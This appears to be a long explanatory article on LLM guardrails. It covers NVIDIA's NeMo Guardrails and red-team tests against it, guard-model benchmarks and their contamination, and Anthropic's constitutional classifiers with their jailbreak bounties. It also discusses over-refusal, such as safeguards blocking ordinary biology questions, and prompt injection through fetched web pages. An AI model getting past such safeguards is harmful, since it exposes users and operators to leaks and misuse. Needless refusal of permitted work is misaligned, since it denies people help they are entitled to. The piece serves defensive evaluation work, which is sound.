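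The chatbot then handled the first three questions almost flawlessly. In reply to the fourth, it recommended plan 55, with 30 gigabytes of data a month for 69.99. There was no plan 55, no real plan included that much data, and none cost as much. The fact-checking rail did not block the answer. According to Robust Intelligence, NVIDIA explained that the model had difficulty verifying many facts in one query. Nobody had tried to trick the chatbot, so an honest customer could have run into the same problem.

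The third test was whether a rail could keep private data out of a chatbot's replies. The testers gave the chatbot an invented table of employees that included a stand-in for social security numbers. NeMo Guardrails had no rail for this, so they wrote one. Their first version searched for a word, the second searched for text in the format of the numbers, and the third used a model to judge each reply. None was enough. The testers warned that they were new to the product and that both their rail and their instructions to the judging model might be poor.

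### NVIDIA's response

Robust Intelligence shared its findings with NVIDIA. In the second post, it wrote that NVIDIA had welcomed the feedback, resolved one issue and planned to address the others in future releases. According to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023), after the newspaper asked NVIDIA for comment, the company told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes. The request may have led NVIDIA to make the fix sooner, or only to report it sooner. Neither account identifies the fault, so integrators could not have used them to check whether a particular version still had it.

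The newspaper also reported that Robust Intelligence had advised its clients to avoid the product. The company was kinder in its own posts, where it called the toolkit an "impressive effort" that was moving in the right direction and acknowledged that NVIDIA had clearly said it was not ready for production.

Cohen replied that the software was a "starting point" and that NVIDIA had released it for people to explore, comment on and improve. He said the tests had "identified additional steps that would be needed to deploy a production application". This was a fair description of version 0.1.0, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark in April that the system solved the problem. He also said that NVIDIA had received no other reports of misbehaviour, but he declined to say how many businesses used the toolkit, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it worked reliably.

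Robust Intelligence stood to gain from bad results, and it ended both posts by offering a demonstration of its own product, AI Firewall. It did not publish AI Firewall's results on the same three tests, which would have been the most useful comparison for a buyer. These are reasons to discount its advice about which product to use. They matter less for the findings, because anyone could download version 0.1.0 and try the jobs-report example.

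### Was the toolkit at fault?

The employee-data test is the weakest evidence against the toolkit. Robust Intelligence supplied the data and the rail, and acknowledged that NVIDIA discouraged using rails this way. The *Financial Times* led with this leak but did not mention that the employees were invented or that the testers had written the rail.

The test is still persuasive as an argument about design. A filter on the chatbot's replies has to recognise a private number in every form a model might use. Robust Intelligence expected better models to make this harder, because they would follow an attacker's instructions more faithfully. It recommended removing private data before it reached the chatbot, or not connecting the chatbot to that data at all. It applied this advice to firewalls as well as guardrails, and therefore to its own product.

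The jobs-report test is harder to judge. NVIDIA had supplied the whole configuration but had also told developers not to rely on it unchanged. Better rules might well have kept the chatbot on topic. They would have helped less with the changes after restarts, and Robust Intelligence argued that some of this behaviour seemed to have a more fundamental cause than immature rails. Robust Intelligence was probably right, although a few sessions with one model are too little evidence to tell how much of the problem came from NVIDIA's code.

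The phone-plan test is the strongest evidence of a defect in the toolkit. NVIDIA advertised fact-checking as a feature, the testers used it for its intended purpose, and NVIDIA accepted that the method worked poorly with so many facts. A developer could have worked around the defect by writing a few lines of ordinary code to look up the plan number in the list. NVIDIA recommended this kind of customisation, but a developer would have had to know that the supplied rail needed it.

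### Three properties of a good guardrail

Robust Intelligence also proposed three properties that any guardrail or firewall should have. Let \(g(x,h)\) be a guardrail's decision to allow or block a message \(x\) that follows a conversation \(h\).

- **Deterministic correctness.** The guardrail should respond to the same prompts correctly every time, so \(g(x,h)\) should not change from one run to the next.
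- **Proper use of memory.** A user should not be able to turn a block into an allow by choosing what to say earlier, in \(h\). The guardrail should also notice when a conversation drifts off topic over many messages.
- **Intent idempotency.** Rewording a message should not change the decision. If \(x\) and \(x'\) mean the same thing, then \(g(x,h) = g(x',h)\). Mathematicians would call this invariance, because "idempotent" normally describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

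Improving one of these properties can weaken another. A guardrail that searches for fixed phrases always makes the same decision about the same message and has no memory to exploit, but rewording the message can easily change that decision. A language model is less affected by rewording but may give a different answer tomorrow. A guardrail that checks each message in isolation is unaffected by anything said earlier, so it can't detect a conversation that drifts slowly.

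No guardrail that relies on a model will fully have all three properties, and Robust Intelligence did not say how close one must come, so the properties are more useful as a test plan. An integrator can send the same messages after several restarts, send reworded versions, and repeat them late in a long conversation, counting how often the decision changes. The plan should include plenty of harmless messages, because the decisions of a guardrail that blocks everything would never change either.

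### The first beta

NVIDIA made its largest early changes in version 0.6.0, the first beta, around December 2023. It wrote that the release built on several months of feedback. It did not name Robust Intelligence, but several changes match the three tests. NVIDIA merged the original examples into one new sample chatbot. It added fact-checking with AlignScore, a model trained to assess whether one text supports another, so developers no longer had to use a general-purpose model for this. It also added Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to detect sensitive data, and published results from a vulnerability scan of a sample chatbot for the first time.

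According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the next release, 0.6.1, replaced text-davinci-003 in every configuration and example because the model was deprecated. After that, nobody testing the current version could repeat the 2023 experiments exactly, since both the example and its model had changed. For the same reason, the old results are poor evidence about later versions and cannot show that they are safe.

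In the README for version 0.12.0, which Ecosyste.ms copied in March 2025, NVIDIA said it expected Colang 2.0 to leave beta and become the default in that version. But the older Colang 1.0 was still the default in May 2026.

### Selling it before the warning came off

In early 2025 NVIDIA introduced three NIM microservices for the toolkit, which are models packaged with the software needed to run them on a company's servers. One checks for unsafe content, one keeps conversations on approved topics, and one detects jailbreaks. NVIDIA trained the content-safety model on over 35,000 human-labelled examples. Integrators could now use small guard models built for one job each, which was a real technical change from 2023.

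NVIDIA announced at the same time that Amdocs, Cerence AI and Lowe's were using NeMo Guardrails. A Lowe's executive referred to "recent deployments", and one from Cerence said the toolkit helped the company provide "hallucination-free responses" in cars. NVIDIA gave no error rates to support this claim. Months later, in the October 2025 README for version 0.17.0, NVIDIA still recommended against production use. These customers may have relied on the supported microservices and done extensive testing of their own, but NVIDIA did not explain the difference in its announcement.

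The terms for the microservice are clearer. NVIDIA offers it free for research, development and testing, and gives companies a 90-day licence to try NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its paid software platform, in production.

By version 0.21.0, released on 12 March 2026, NVIDIA had removed the warning against production use from the package description but still called the release a beta. It had dropped the beta label by late May. NVIDIA also softened its advice on the built-in guardrails, though integrators still have to do much the same work. In October 2025 it said that production use required "further development and testing", whereas in 2026 it made developers responsible for ensuring that the guardrails meet their requirements.

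### What changed in the code

Version 0.21.0 also introduced the IORails engine, which can run several input or output checks at once. Version 0.22.0 followed on 22 May 2026. According to GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the changelog, the new version extended IORails to replies that the user sees as the model writes them, and added detailed tracing. It also made LangChain, a third-party toolkit for connecting language models to other software, optional to install. Customers had asked NVIDIA to depend less on LangChain.

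Another change shortens the wait for a reply. Normally, the model starts only after the input rails have checked the user's message. With what NVIDIA calls speculative generation, both start together, and the toolkit holds back the reply until the message passes. The user then waits only as long as the slower of the two takes. If the rails take half a second and the model takes two seconds, the airline's customer waits two seconds instead of two and a half. The airline pays for a wasted reply whenever the rails block a message. The approach would not suit a rail that masks card numbers, because the masking has to finish before the model sees the message.

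Some of the improvements concern security more than accuracy. In November 2025, version 0.18.0 fixed how policy violations are handled when several rails run in parallel, so that they reliably stop the request. In version 0.22.0, NVIDIA switched its jailbreak-detection model from a pickle file, a Python format that can run code when opened, to ONNX, a format designed for storing models.

Version 0.22.0 also began sending NVIDIA anonymous usage reports, which users can turn off. They include the number of active rails and the names of the built-in features in use, but no prompts or replies. NVIDIA should now have a much better idea of how many people use the toolkit, which Cohen declined to say in 2023, but it can't tell from the reports how often a guardrail misses something harmful.

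NVIDIA made some of its most important repairs after it dropped the warning. Version 0.24.0 included the fail-closed fixes to IORails and corrected a fault in the toolkit's server, which could report a pass when the requested checks could not run. The server now returns an error instead. Integrators who took the warning's removal as a sign that the code was stable would have adopted a new engine with faults of this kind.

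### Red Hat's version

On 1 September 2026 Red Hat, which sells supported open-source software to businesses, called NeMo Guardrails "enterprise-ready" and said it was working with NVIDIA to develop and support it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how customers can run the toolkit as a service within OpenShift AI, the company's platform for running models. Customers can also apply the same rails to the requests that agents send to other software.

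Red Hat contributed a feature to version 0.23 that lets developers use a ready-made text classifier as a rail, and its article includes a small demonstration. The author tried 7 attacks and 6 harmless questions. A long list of forbidden phrases caught 3 of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4 of the harmless questions. The classifier, a guard model with 200 million parameters, caught 6 of the attacks and blocked none of the harmless questions. Each check took about 90 milliseconds on a laptop.

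The classifier was clearly better on these prompts, but the author had chosen several of them to expose the phrase list's weaknesses. Even if the 7 attacks had been a random sample, catching 6 would be consistent with a true recall between about 42% and 99%. The demonstration shows developers how to compare two rails. It was not the basis for calling the toolkit enterprise-ready, and the article contains no other measurements that could support that claim.

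Vendor support has practical value that a recall figure would not measure. In version 0.24.0, NVIDIA removed the installation option for the classifier feature, so developers now have to install two other packages themselves. A company using the free library has to notice and adapt to such changes, but a vendor that packages the toolkit can do this for its customers.

| When | What happened | Kind of change |
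|---|---|---|
| About December 2023 | Version 0.6.0 adds dedicated fact-checking and detection of personal data | Technical; first beta label |
| Early 2025 | NVIDIA introduces three guard models as microservices | Technical and commercial |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | NVIDIA removes the warning against production use | Label |
| March 2026 | Version 0.21.0 adds the IORails engine | Technical |
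| May 2026 | NVIDIA drops "beta" from the README | Label |
| May 2026 | Version 0.22.0 extends IORails and makes LangChain optional | Technical |
| September 2026 | Red Hat calls the toolkit "enterprise-ready" and says it supports it | Label and support |
| By November 2026 | Version 0.24.0 stops several kinds of broken check from counting as a pass | Technical |

Fixes help only users who install them, and at least 54% of the toolkit's downloads in the quarter to late November 2026 were of versions older than 0.24.0, according to pepy.tech. Some of these downloads will have happened before 0.24.0 was available, and many came from automated systems. Version 0.11.0, a beta from before March 2025, still had about 27,500 downloads.

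## Why do guardrails do worse in service than in tests?

A guardrail is usually less accurate in service than in its developer's tests, even if the integrator always runs the newest version. Developers tend to test on data with far more attacks than a real service receives, and that data often resembles what they trained the model on. Real customers also hold long conversations, expect quick answers and write differently after a refusal.

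### One harmful request in a thousand

Suppose a large service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its guardrail has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The guardrail catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are correct.

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right the precision. If \(\pi\) is the share of requests that are harmful, \(r\) the recall and \(f\) the false-positive rate, then

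\[
\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}
\]

On a test set that is half harmful, the same guardrail would have a precision of 99%. In service, harmful requests are so rare that precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate \(f\). Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting \(f\) to 0.05% would raise it to about 66% and leave about 500 false alarms a day.

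If staff took a minute to review each alarm, the guardrail with the 1% rate would occupy 23 people for eight hours a day, and the one with the 0.05% rate would occupy three. A service that blocks flagged requests without review will mistakenly block some of its customers' harmless requests. The operator can reduce complaints by raising the score at which the guardrail blocks a message, but the guardrail then misses more harmful messages. Recall can therefore be lower in service than in testing, even if the test was fair.

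Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a guardrail flags none of \(n\) harmless messages, its true rate could still be as high as about \(3/n\), at the usual 95% confidence. A guardrail that flags none of 500 harmless messages could therefore still have a rate of 0.6%, or about 6,000 false alarms a day in this service. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need to test around 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

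### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The calculation above assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in service as in the test. Both usually change because of distribution shift, which means that the data a model receives in use differs from the data its developers trained or tested it on. Recall is an average over different kinds of attack:

\[
r = \sum_k q_k r_k
\]

Here \(q_k\) is the share of attacks that are of kind \(k\), and \(r_k\) is the model's recall on that kind. Suppose a guard model catches 98% of the kinds of attack it learned from and 40% of all others. If familiar kinds make up 95% of the test, the developer will measure a recall of about 95%. If they make up half of the attacks in service, the same model's recall will be 69%. The false-positive rate likewise depends on the mix of harmless messages that customers send.

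The test is even less informative if it includes prompts from the training data, a problem known as contamination. The number of public collections of jailbreak prompts is limited, and developers train on the same collections that evaluators later use as tests. A model can then score well partly by memorizing the answers.

Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tried to measure this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Young ran ten open guard models from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public sources, such as JailbreakBench (a standard set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests) and OpenAssistant (a collection of ordinary conversations). The other 145 were new, and 135 of those were harmful.

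All ten models did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Ten of the 145 were harmless, so it must have caught between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones, depending on how many harmless ones it allowed.

Young suggests that contamination explains the gap. It probably contributed, but the new prompts also covered kinds of attack that may be rarer in the public collections, so even a model that had never seen those collections might have done worse on them. Testing new prompts written in the same style as the old ones would help separate the two explanations. The sample is small, but Young's margin of error for the new prompts, about 8 percentage points, is far too little to explain a gap of 57 points. The paper also has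 a minor counting error, since its listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445.

IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in score from public to new prompts, 6.5 points. Young argues that evaluators should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts, but a small drop doesn't mean a model is accurate. Young reports that the models scored between 3% and 50% on new prompts, so this one can't have scored much above 56% on the public ones. An integrator needs to know a model's score on unfamiliar prompts as well as the size of the drop.

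The study also shows why recall and false positives should be considered together. The Llama Guard models allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts, which would please customers, but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Two other models sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict. An integrator's software therefore needs to handle answers that are neither "allow" nor "block", normally by blocking the prompt.

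*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a comparison of several detectors on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. One of them, protectai-v2, had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on the 200 prompts, which means it caught none of the harmful ones. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but it also proposes a competing detector, so its authors had an interest in the result.

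A mismatch between the tool's purpose and the test seems at least as likely an explanation. The developers of protectai-v2 trained it to detect prompt injection, whereas JailbreakBench consists largely of plain requests for harmful or harmless things. A detector trained to find hidden instructions is unlikely to flag a plain request. In tests by SingGuard-NSFA's developers, what appears to be the same detector caught 66% of attacks from public datasets about agents. The gap between that result and the score of zero on JailbreakBench suggests that the match between purpose and test matters a great deal, perhaps more than memorisation.

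Llama Guard 3 varies almost as much. The 8-billion-parameter version caught at most 21.8% of harmful prompts in Young's study, but 87% of the same public agent attacks in the SingGuard-NSFA tests. Differences in how the evaluators prompted the model and read its answers may explain part of the gap. An integrator who had seen only one of the two studies would have been badly misled about the model.

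### SingGuard-NSFA's own figures

SingGuard-NSFA comes from a security laboratory at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. According to the developers' paper, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the F1 scores above 94% that Help Net Security reported apply to only two of the three test sets, both of which the developers built. The four models scored between 88.2% and 91.3% on the third, which the developers adapted from five public datasets.

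The developers' own two test sets are large, with 63,431 user requests and 29,972 agent responses, but they were made by the same process as the training data. Language models wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples, other models labelled them, and a translation program translated them into more than a hundred languages. As precautions, the developers used different instructions to generate the tests, removed near-duplicates of training examples and had seven models vote on each label. However, two of those seven had also labelled or checked the training data. A high score therefore shows that SingGuard-NSFA has learned to match the labels given by models like those used to make its training data. Human reviewers might have labelled some of the examples differently.

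The third set is a better test of unfamiliar data because other researchers wrote the original 562 examples. The F1 score of the largest model fell from 96.95% to 91.29% in its slower mode, which looks modest. F1 ignores the harmless messages that a guardrail correctly allows, though, so it can hide a high false-positive rate. The paper does not list false-positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the precision, the recall and the number of examples of each kind:

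\[
f = \frac{r\,N_{+}}{N_{-}}\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)
\]

\(N_{+}\) and \(N_{-}\) are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the test. They are 29,474 and 33,957 for the user requests in the developers' own set, and 2,315 and 1,120 for the public data.

| Mode of the largest model | Test set | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
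| Slow, with written analysis | Own requests | 98.64% | 95.32% | 96.95% | 4.2% |
| Slow, with written analysis | Public data | 97.58% | 85.76% | 91.29% | 33% |
| Fast | Own requests | 98.73% | 94.10% | 96.36% | 5.4% |
| Fast | Public data | 98.88% | 84.68% | 91.23% | 37% |

On unfamiliar data the model still caught nearly all the attacks, but it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless examples. Even at the 5.4% rate, the service with a million requests a day would have about 54,000 false alarms daily. The real number would probably be lower, because most customers' messages look nothing like an attack, while the developers deliberately wrote harmless examples that resemble attacks and the public data also comes from research on attacks. The paper has no results from live traffic, so an integrator can't tell from it how much lower.

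The tests also have limited language coverage. They span 133 languages, but all the non-English text was machine-translated by the same program that produced the training data. People who speak those languages use slang, make spelling mistakes and switch languages mid-sentence. The public set has 3,435 examples, an average of about 26 per language, which is too few for a useful estimate of recall in any one language.

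SingGuard-NSFA is designed to detect security threats to agents, such as password theft or tool misuse, and its developers state that it does not cover violence, pornography or drugs. It covers 8 of the 17 agent threats listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Several of the other nine involve more than one agent or need a sandbox to guard against them. An airline that wanted to block abusive messages would need a second guard model or an extra classifier on top of this one, which would have its own error rates.

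The comparison with competing models has a similar limitation. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught only 12% of the attacks in SingGuard-NSFA's main test. Meta built that small model to detect prompt injection and jailbreaks in eight languages, while the test covers five kinds of threat in 133 languages. The low score is useful to an integrator who was planning to use Prompt Guard 2 for all of those threats and languages, but it isn't evidence that the model is bad at the job Meta designed it for.

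### Long conversations and quick answers

Ant Group's developers restricted SingGuard-NSFA to risks that a reader could recognise from a single message or reply. This makes the model faster and easier to run on many servers, but it can't detect a harmful request spread over several messages.

Long conversations also increase the number of innocent customers who meet a refusal. If a guardrail checks \(m\) messages in a conversation and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

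\[
1 - (1-f)^m
\]

If errors were independent, a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 1% per message would raise a false alarm in 18% of harmless 20-message conversations, compared with 1% of them at a rate of 0.05%. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so a nurse who asks about drug doses may get several refusals while most customers get none. Some guardrails also carry mistakes forward, as Robust Intelligence found when NeMo Guardrails rejected an ordinary question at the end of a long session.

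Checking a reply while the model is still writing it is even harder. In most tests the classifier reads the finished text, but in a live chat it has to predict after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the reply will become harmful, and one false alarm stops the reply. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 5% of harmless 500-token replies would be cut off. Scores for neighbouring tokens are similar in practice, so the real figure would be lower, but developers still have to prevent a single odd score from blocking a reply.

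In service, a guardrail must check messages quickly without costing the operator much. In its developers' tests, SingGuard-NSFA's fast mode took 45 to 57 milliseconds per check on one NVIDIA A100, an expensive data-centre processor, with one message at a time and no queue. At 57 milliseconds per message, the processor can check about 17 a second, which is enough for a million requests spread evenly over a day, or about 12 a second. It would fall behind if traffic doubled at lunchtime or if the operator also wanted to check replies. Processing several messages together would help, although each customer might then wait slightly longer.

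The slow mode takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per message, so the operator would probably use it only on messages the fast mode has flagged.

A smaller model saves money but makes more mistakes. By the same calculation, the smallest SingGuard-NSFA model had a false-positive rate of about 47% on the public data in fast mode, compared with 37% for the largest. An integrator who installs the cheapest model shouldn't expect the best accuracy reported in a paper.

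### When users adapt

People change their behaviour in response to a guardrail, which a fixed list of test prompts doesn't capture. Attackers try again, and tests that let them adapt generally measure lower protection than tests with fixed prompts. Some innocent customers reword their question, some give up, and others move to a competitor. If enough of them leave, a larger share of the remaining traffic is harmful, and the operator's earlier estimates of precision no longer apply.

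### Anthropic's classifiers: from 44% to 0.05%

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on moving a guardrail from research into service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guard models that check what users send to Claude, the company's chatbot, and what Claude replies. They are named after a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of training examples.

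The researchers first built a prototype to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited outsiders to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. In the service with a million requests a day, that would be 440,000 refusals. The test showed that the classifiers could resist attack when the researchers put almost no limit on false positives, which is much easier than doing so in a usable product.

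The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak reported in that test to a mistake in the software around the classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful reply, but the software let up to 128 more tokens through. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this mistake.

To reduce refusals, the researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed content, chose new blocking scores and trained on more varied examples. They also switched to a smaller model to save computing power. A new version covering the same broad subject area refused about 1.74% of traffic. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In an automated test, this narrower version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The fall from 44% to 0.38% therefore reflects both a better method and a narrower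 subject area.

The 0.38 figure is also imprecise, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The company then opened a version focused on chemical weapons to the public for a week. The system held for five days, but on the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

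*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three main changes in the successor. First, an "exchange classifier" reads each reply together with the user's message, because a reply can look harmless on its own. This improved protection but increased the computation the classifiers needed by half. The researchers then added a first classifier that needs less computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced that first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes while writing its reply, which adds almost no computation.

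The savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the first check costs \(c_1\), the second costs \(c_2\), and the first passes a share \(q\) of exchanges to the second, the average cost per exchange is

\[
C = c_1 + q\,c_2
\]

In the version with two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With \(c_2 = 1\), the total compute is 0.43, and the first check accounts for 77% of it. The probe makes \(c_1\) almost zero and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to roughly 0.055. This eightfold reduction matches what the researchers report. False positives in the first check also do less harm, because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. However, a harmful exchange that the first check misses never reaches the second, so the first has to be very sensitive.

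The researchers measured refusals with a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers run on real traffic but their outputs have no effect on users. Over one month starting in December 2025, the final system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System in the 2026 paper | Refusals on live traffic | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
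|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system, with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from two different measurements. Cunningham and colleagues found that a first-generation system refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions. The large improvement is in cost, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model, down from 23.7%.

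The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, but that rate is based on one discovery. With so little data, the true rate could be as high as 0.028, above the first generation's 0.019. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

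A shadow deployment is a good way to count refusals, but users never see a refusal, so they have no reason to adapt. The researchers also can't easily calculate recall from live traffic, because they would have to find the harmful requests that the classifiers missed. The refusal rate does limit which combinations of recall and share of harmful requests are possible. If recall were 95%, a total refusal rate of 0.05% would be possible only if fewer than about one request in 1,900 were harmful, even with no false positives. That is plausible for a system that looks only for help with weapons of mass destruction, but not for one that has to block every kind of abuse.

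Anthropic's system is not open source. The researchers left some details out of the first paper for security reasons, and the probe uses calculations inside Claude that customers never see. Independent evaluators therefore can't repeat the measurements as Young could with open guard models. Anthropic did, however, invite several outside groups to attack various versions. An integrator that runs an open model could build its own probe and use the same two-step design, but it would have to collect training data and measure the error rates itself.

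### False positives return with Fable 5

Anthropic's later experience shows that a low refusal rate under one set of rules may not hold when those rules change. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, which it considered capable enough in biology to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Its safeguards again used classifiers with a constitution, but this time Anthropic chose to block almost all biology questions and accept many false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Blocked questions went to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic called a fallback.

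Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a fallback, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Users started reporting false positives within hours, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that ordinary cancer terminology had set off the safeguards. These complaints are compatible with the 5% figure. If 4% of sessions were about biology, and all of them triggered a fallback and no others did, the overall rate would be only 4%, but the model would be close to useless for biologists. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder form of this in 2025, when refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole.

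Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to separate everyday questions from dangerous ones. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in the company's testing. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

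Fewer fallbacks are an improvement only if the classifiers still stop dangerous requests. Customers complain about false positives within hours, but nobody complains about a harmful request that got through. An operator that adjusts its guardrail in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more permissive, unless the operator also keeps measuring recall.

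## What must be added before a product can depend on the tool?

Measuring recall and false positives is one of several jobs to finish before relying on an open-source safety tool in a live service. The maintainer can do a few of them once for everybody, such as signing releases and documenting what happens when a check breaks. The integrator has to do most of the rest, because they depend on its own customers, data and tolerance for refusals. An integrator that chooses the scores at which it blocks content before deciding what it wants to block will probably have to choose them again.

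### Deciding what the tool has to stop

A threat model lists what a company wants to protect, who might attack it, how, and which control should stop them. At the airline, a customer might talk the chatbot into a refund she isn't owed. A stranger might hide instructions in a web page that the chatbot fetches. An employee might read customers' conversations in the logs. A guardrail on incoming messages helps against the customer, but it won't stop the stranger unless it also checks fetched text, and it can't stop the employee from reading the logs.

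Without such a list, a company can easily assume that a popular tool covers everything. The maintainer can help by publishing the tool's limits, as Ant Group did for SingGuard-NSFA, but only the integrator knows what its chatbot can access.

To look for gaps, a team can use the four layers into which *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI system: the servers, the tools an agent can call, the agent's behaviour and the model. The paper argues that each layer needs a different kind of evidence. Good results from one layer are therefore not evidence about the others. For example, a scanner can recognise an outdated server from its version number, but a team must attack a model many times to estimate how well it resists.

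### Keeping secrets away from the model

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted part of a system must pass checks before a more trusted part acts on it. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* places one directly after the model. It recommends that developers think of the model as "a web browser under the complete control of the user" and trust none of its output.

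In this design, a small internal program contacts the booking system instead of the airline's model. When a customer asks for a refund, the model writes a request as text, and ordinary code extracts the booking number and passes it to the program. The program holds the booking system's password, which the model never sees. It confirms that the logged-in customer owns the booking, rejects any action not on a list of permitted ones, and makes the request with her permissions. If she persuades the chatbot to request a refund for somebody else's ticket, the program blocks it even if every guardrail missed her message.

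NVIDIA also advises developers to avoid having the model make lasting changes where they can. For example, the model can fill in a form and give the user a link to review and submit it. Permission checks can't stop a stranger's hidden instructions from making the chatbot cancel a customer's flight, because the customer is allowed to cancel it. If she has to submit the form herself, she has a chance to notice.

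All of this is the integrator's work, and it is probably the most valuable step because it does not depend on the guardrail's recall.

### Replacing the sample configuration

The start command in NVIDIA's *Run the Guardrails Server* loads a folder of example configurations. This is convenient for trying the server, but if an engineer copied the command into a live system, that system would rely on the examples to protect its customers. The server also includes a chat page for testing. In its *Server Guide* for version 0.14.0, NVIDIA tells operators to disable this page in production, so it stays on unless someone turns it off.

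When the integrator writes its own configuration, the order of the rails can matter as much as their content. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, a rail that masks personal data has to finish before any rail that should receive only the masked text. If the two run at the same time and one sends messages to an outside service, that service receives unmasked data, such as a customer's card number.

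Another setting controls whether the customer sees each piece of a streamed reply before or after the output rails check it. Showing it first makes the chatbot feel faster, but the customer may read a sentence that the rails then block. NVIDIA recommends checking first whenever the policy requires text to be inspected before customers see it.

Maintainers could prevent many of these mistakes by choosing strict defaults. For instance, a server could stop with an error if someone starts it with sample rules outside test mode.

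### Choosing thresholds on the product's own traffic

In Red Hat's sample configuration, the classifier blocks a message at a threshold score of 0.5. That score does not mean the message has a 50% chance of being an attack, especially where attacks are rare. The integrator should choose the threshold by counting the classifier's errors at different settings.

Suppose the airline can tolerate false alarms on 0.1% of harmless messages. It runs the classifier on 20,000 ordinary messages and sets the threshold at the score that only 20 of them exceed. It then measures recall on known attacks at that threshold. If recall is too low, the airline needs a better model or an additional one, because lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms than it can tolerate. It also tests the threshold on new messages, because a threshold usually performs slightly better on the sample used to set it.

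How many new messages are enough? By the \(3/n\) rule for samples without a false alarm, a guardrail that flags none of 3,000 harmless requests has a false-positive rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from the chance of such a result, which is \((1-f)^{3000}\) if the true rate is \(f\). Setting this equal to 5% gives

\[
f = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001
\]

In a service with a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 false alarms a day.

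The calculation holds only if the sample is representative. A sample from one quiet morning, for example, wouldn't support a claim about busier times. The airline should draw the requests at random from all its own traffic, including nights, long conversations and every language its customers use.

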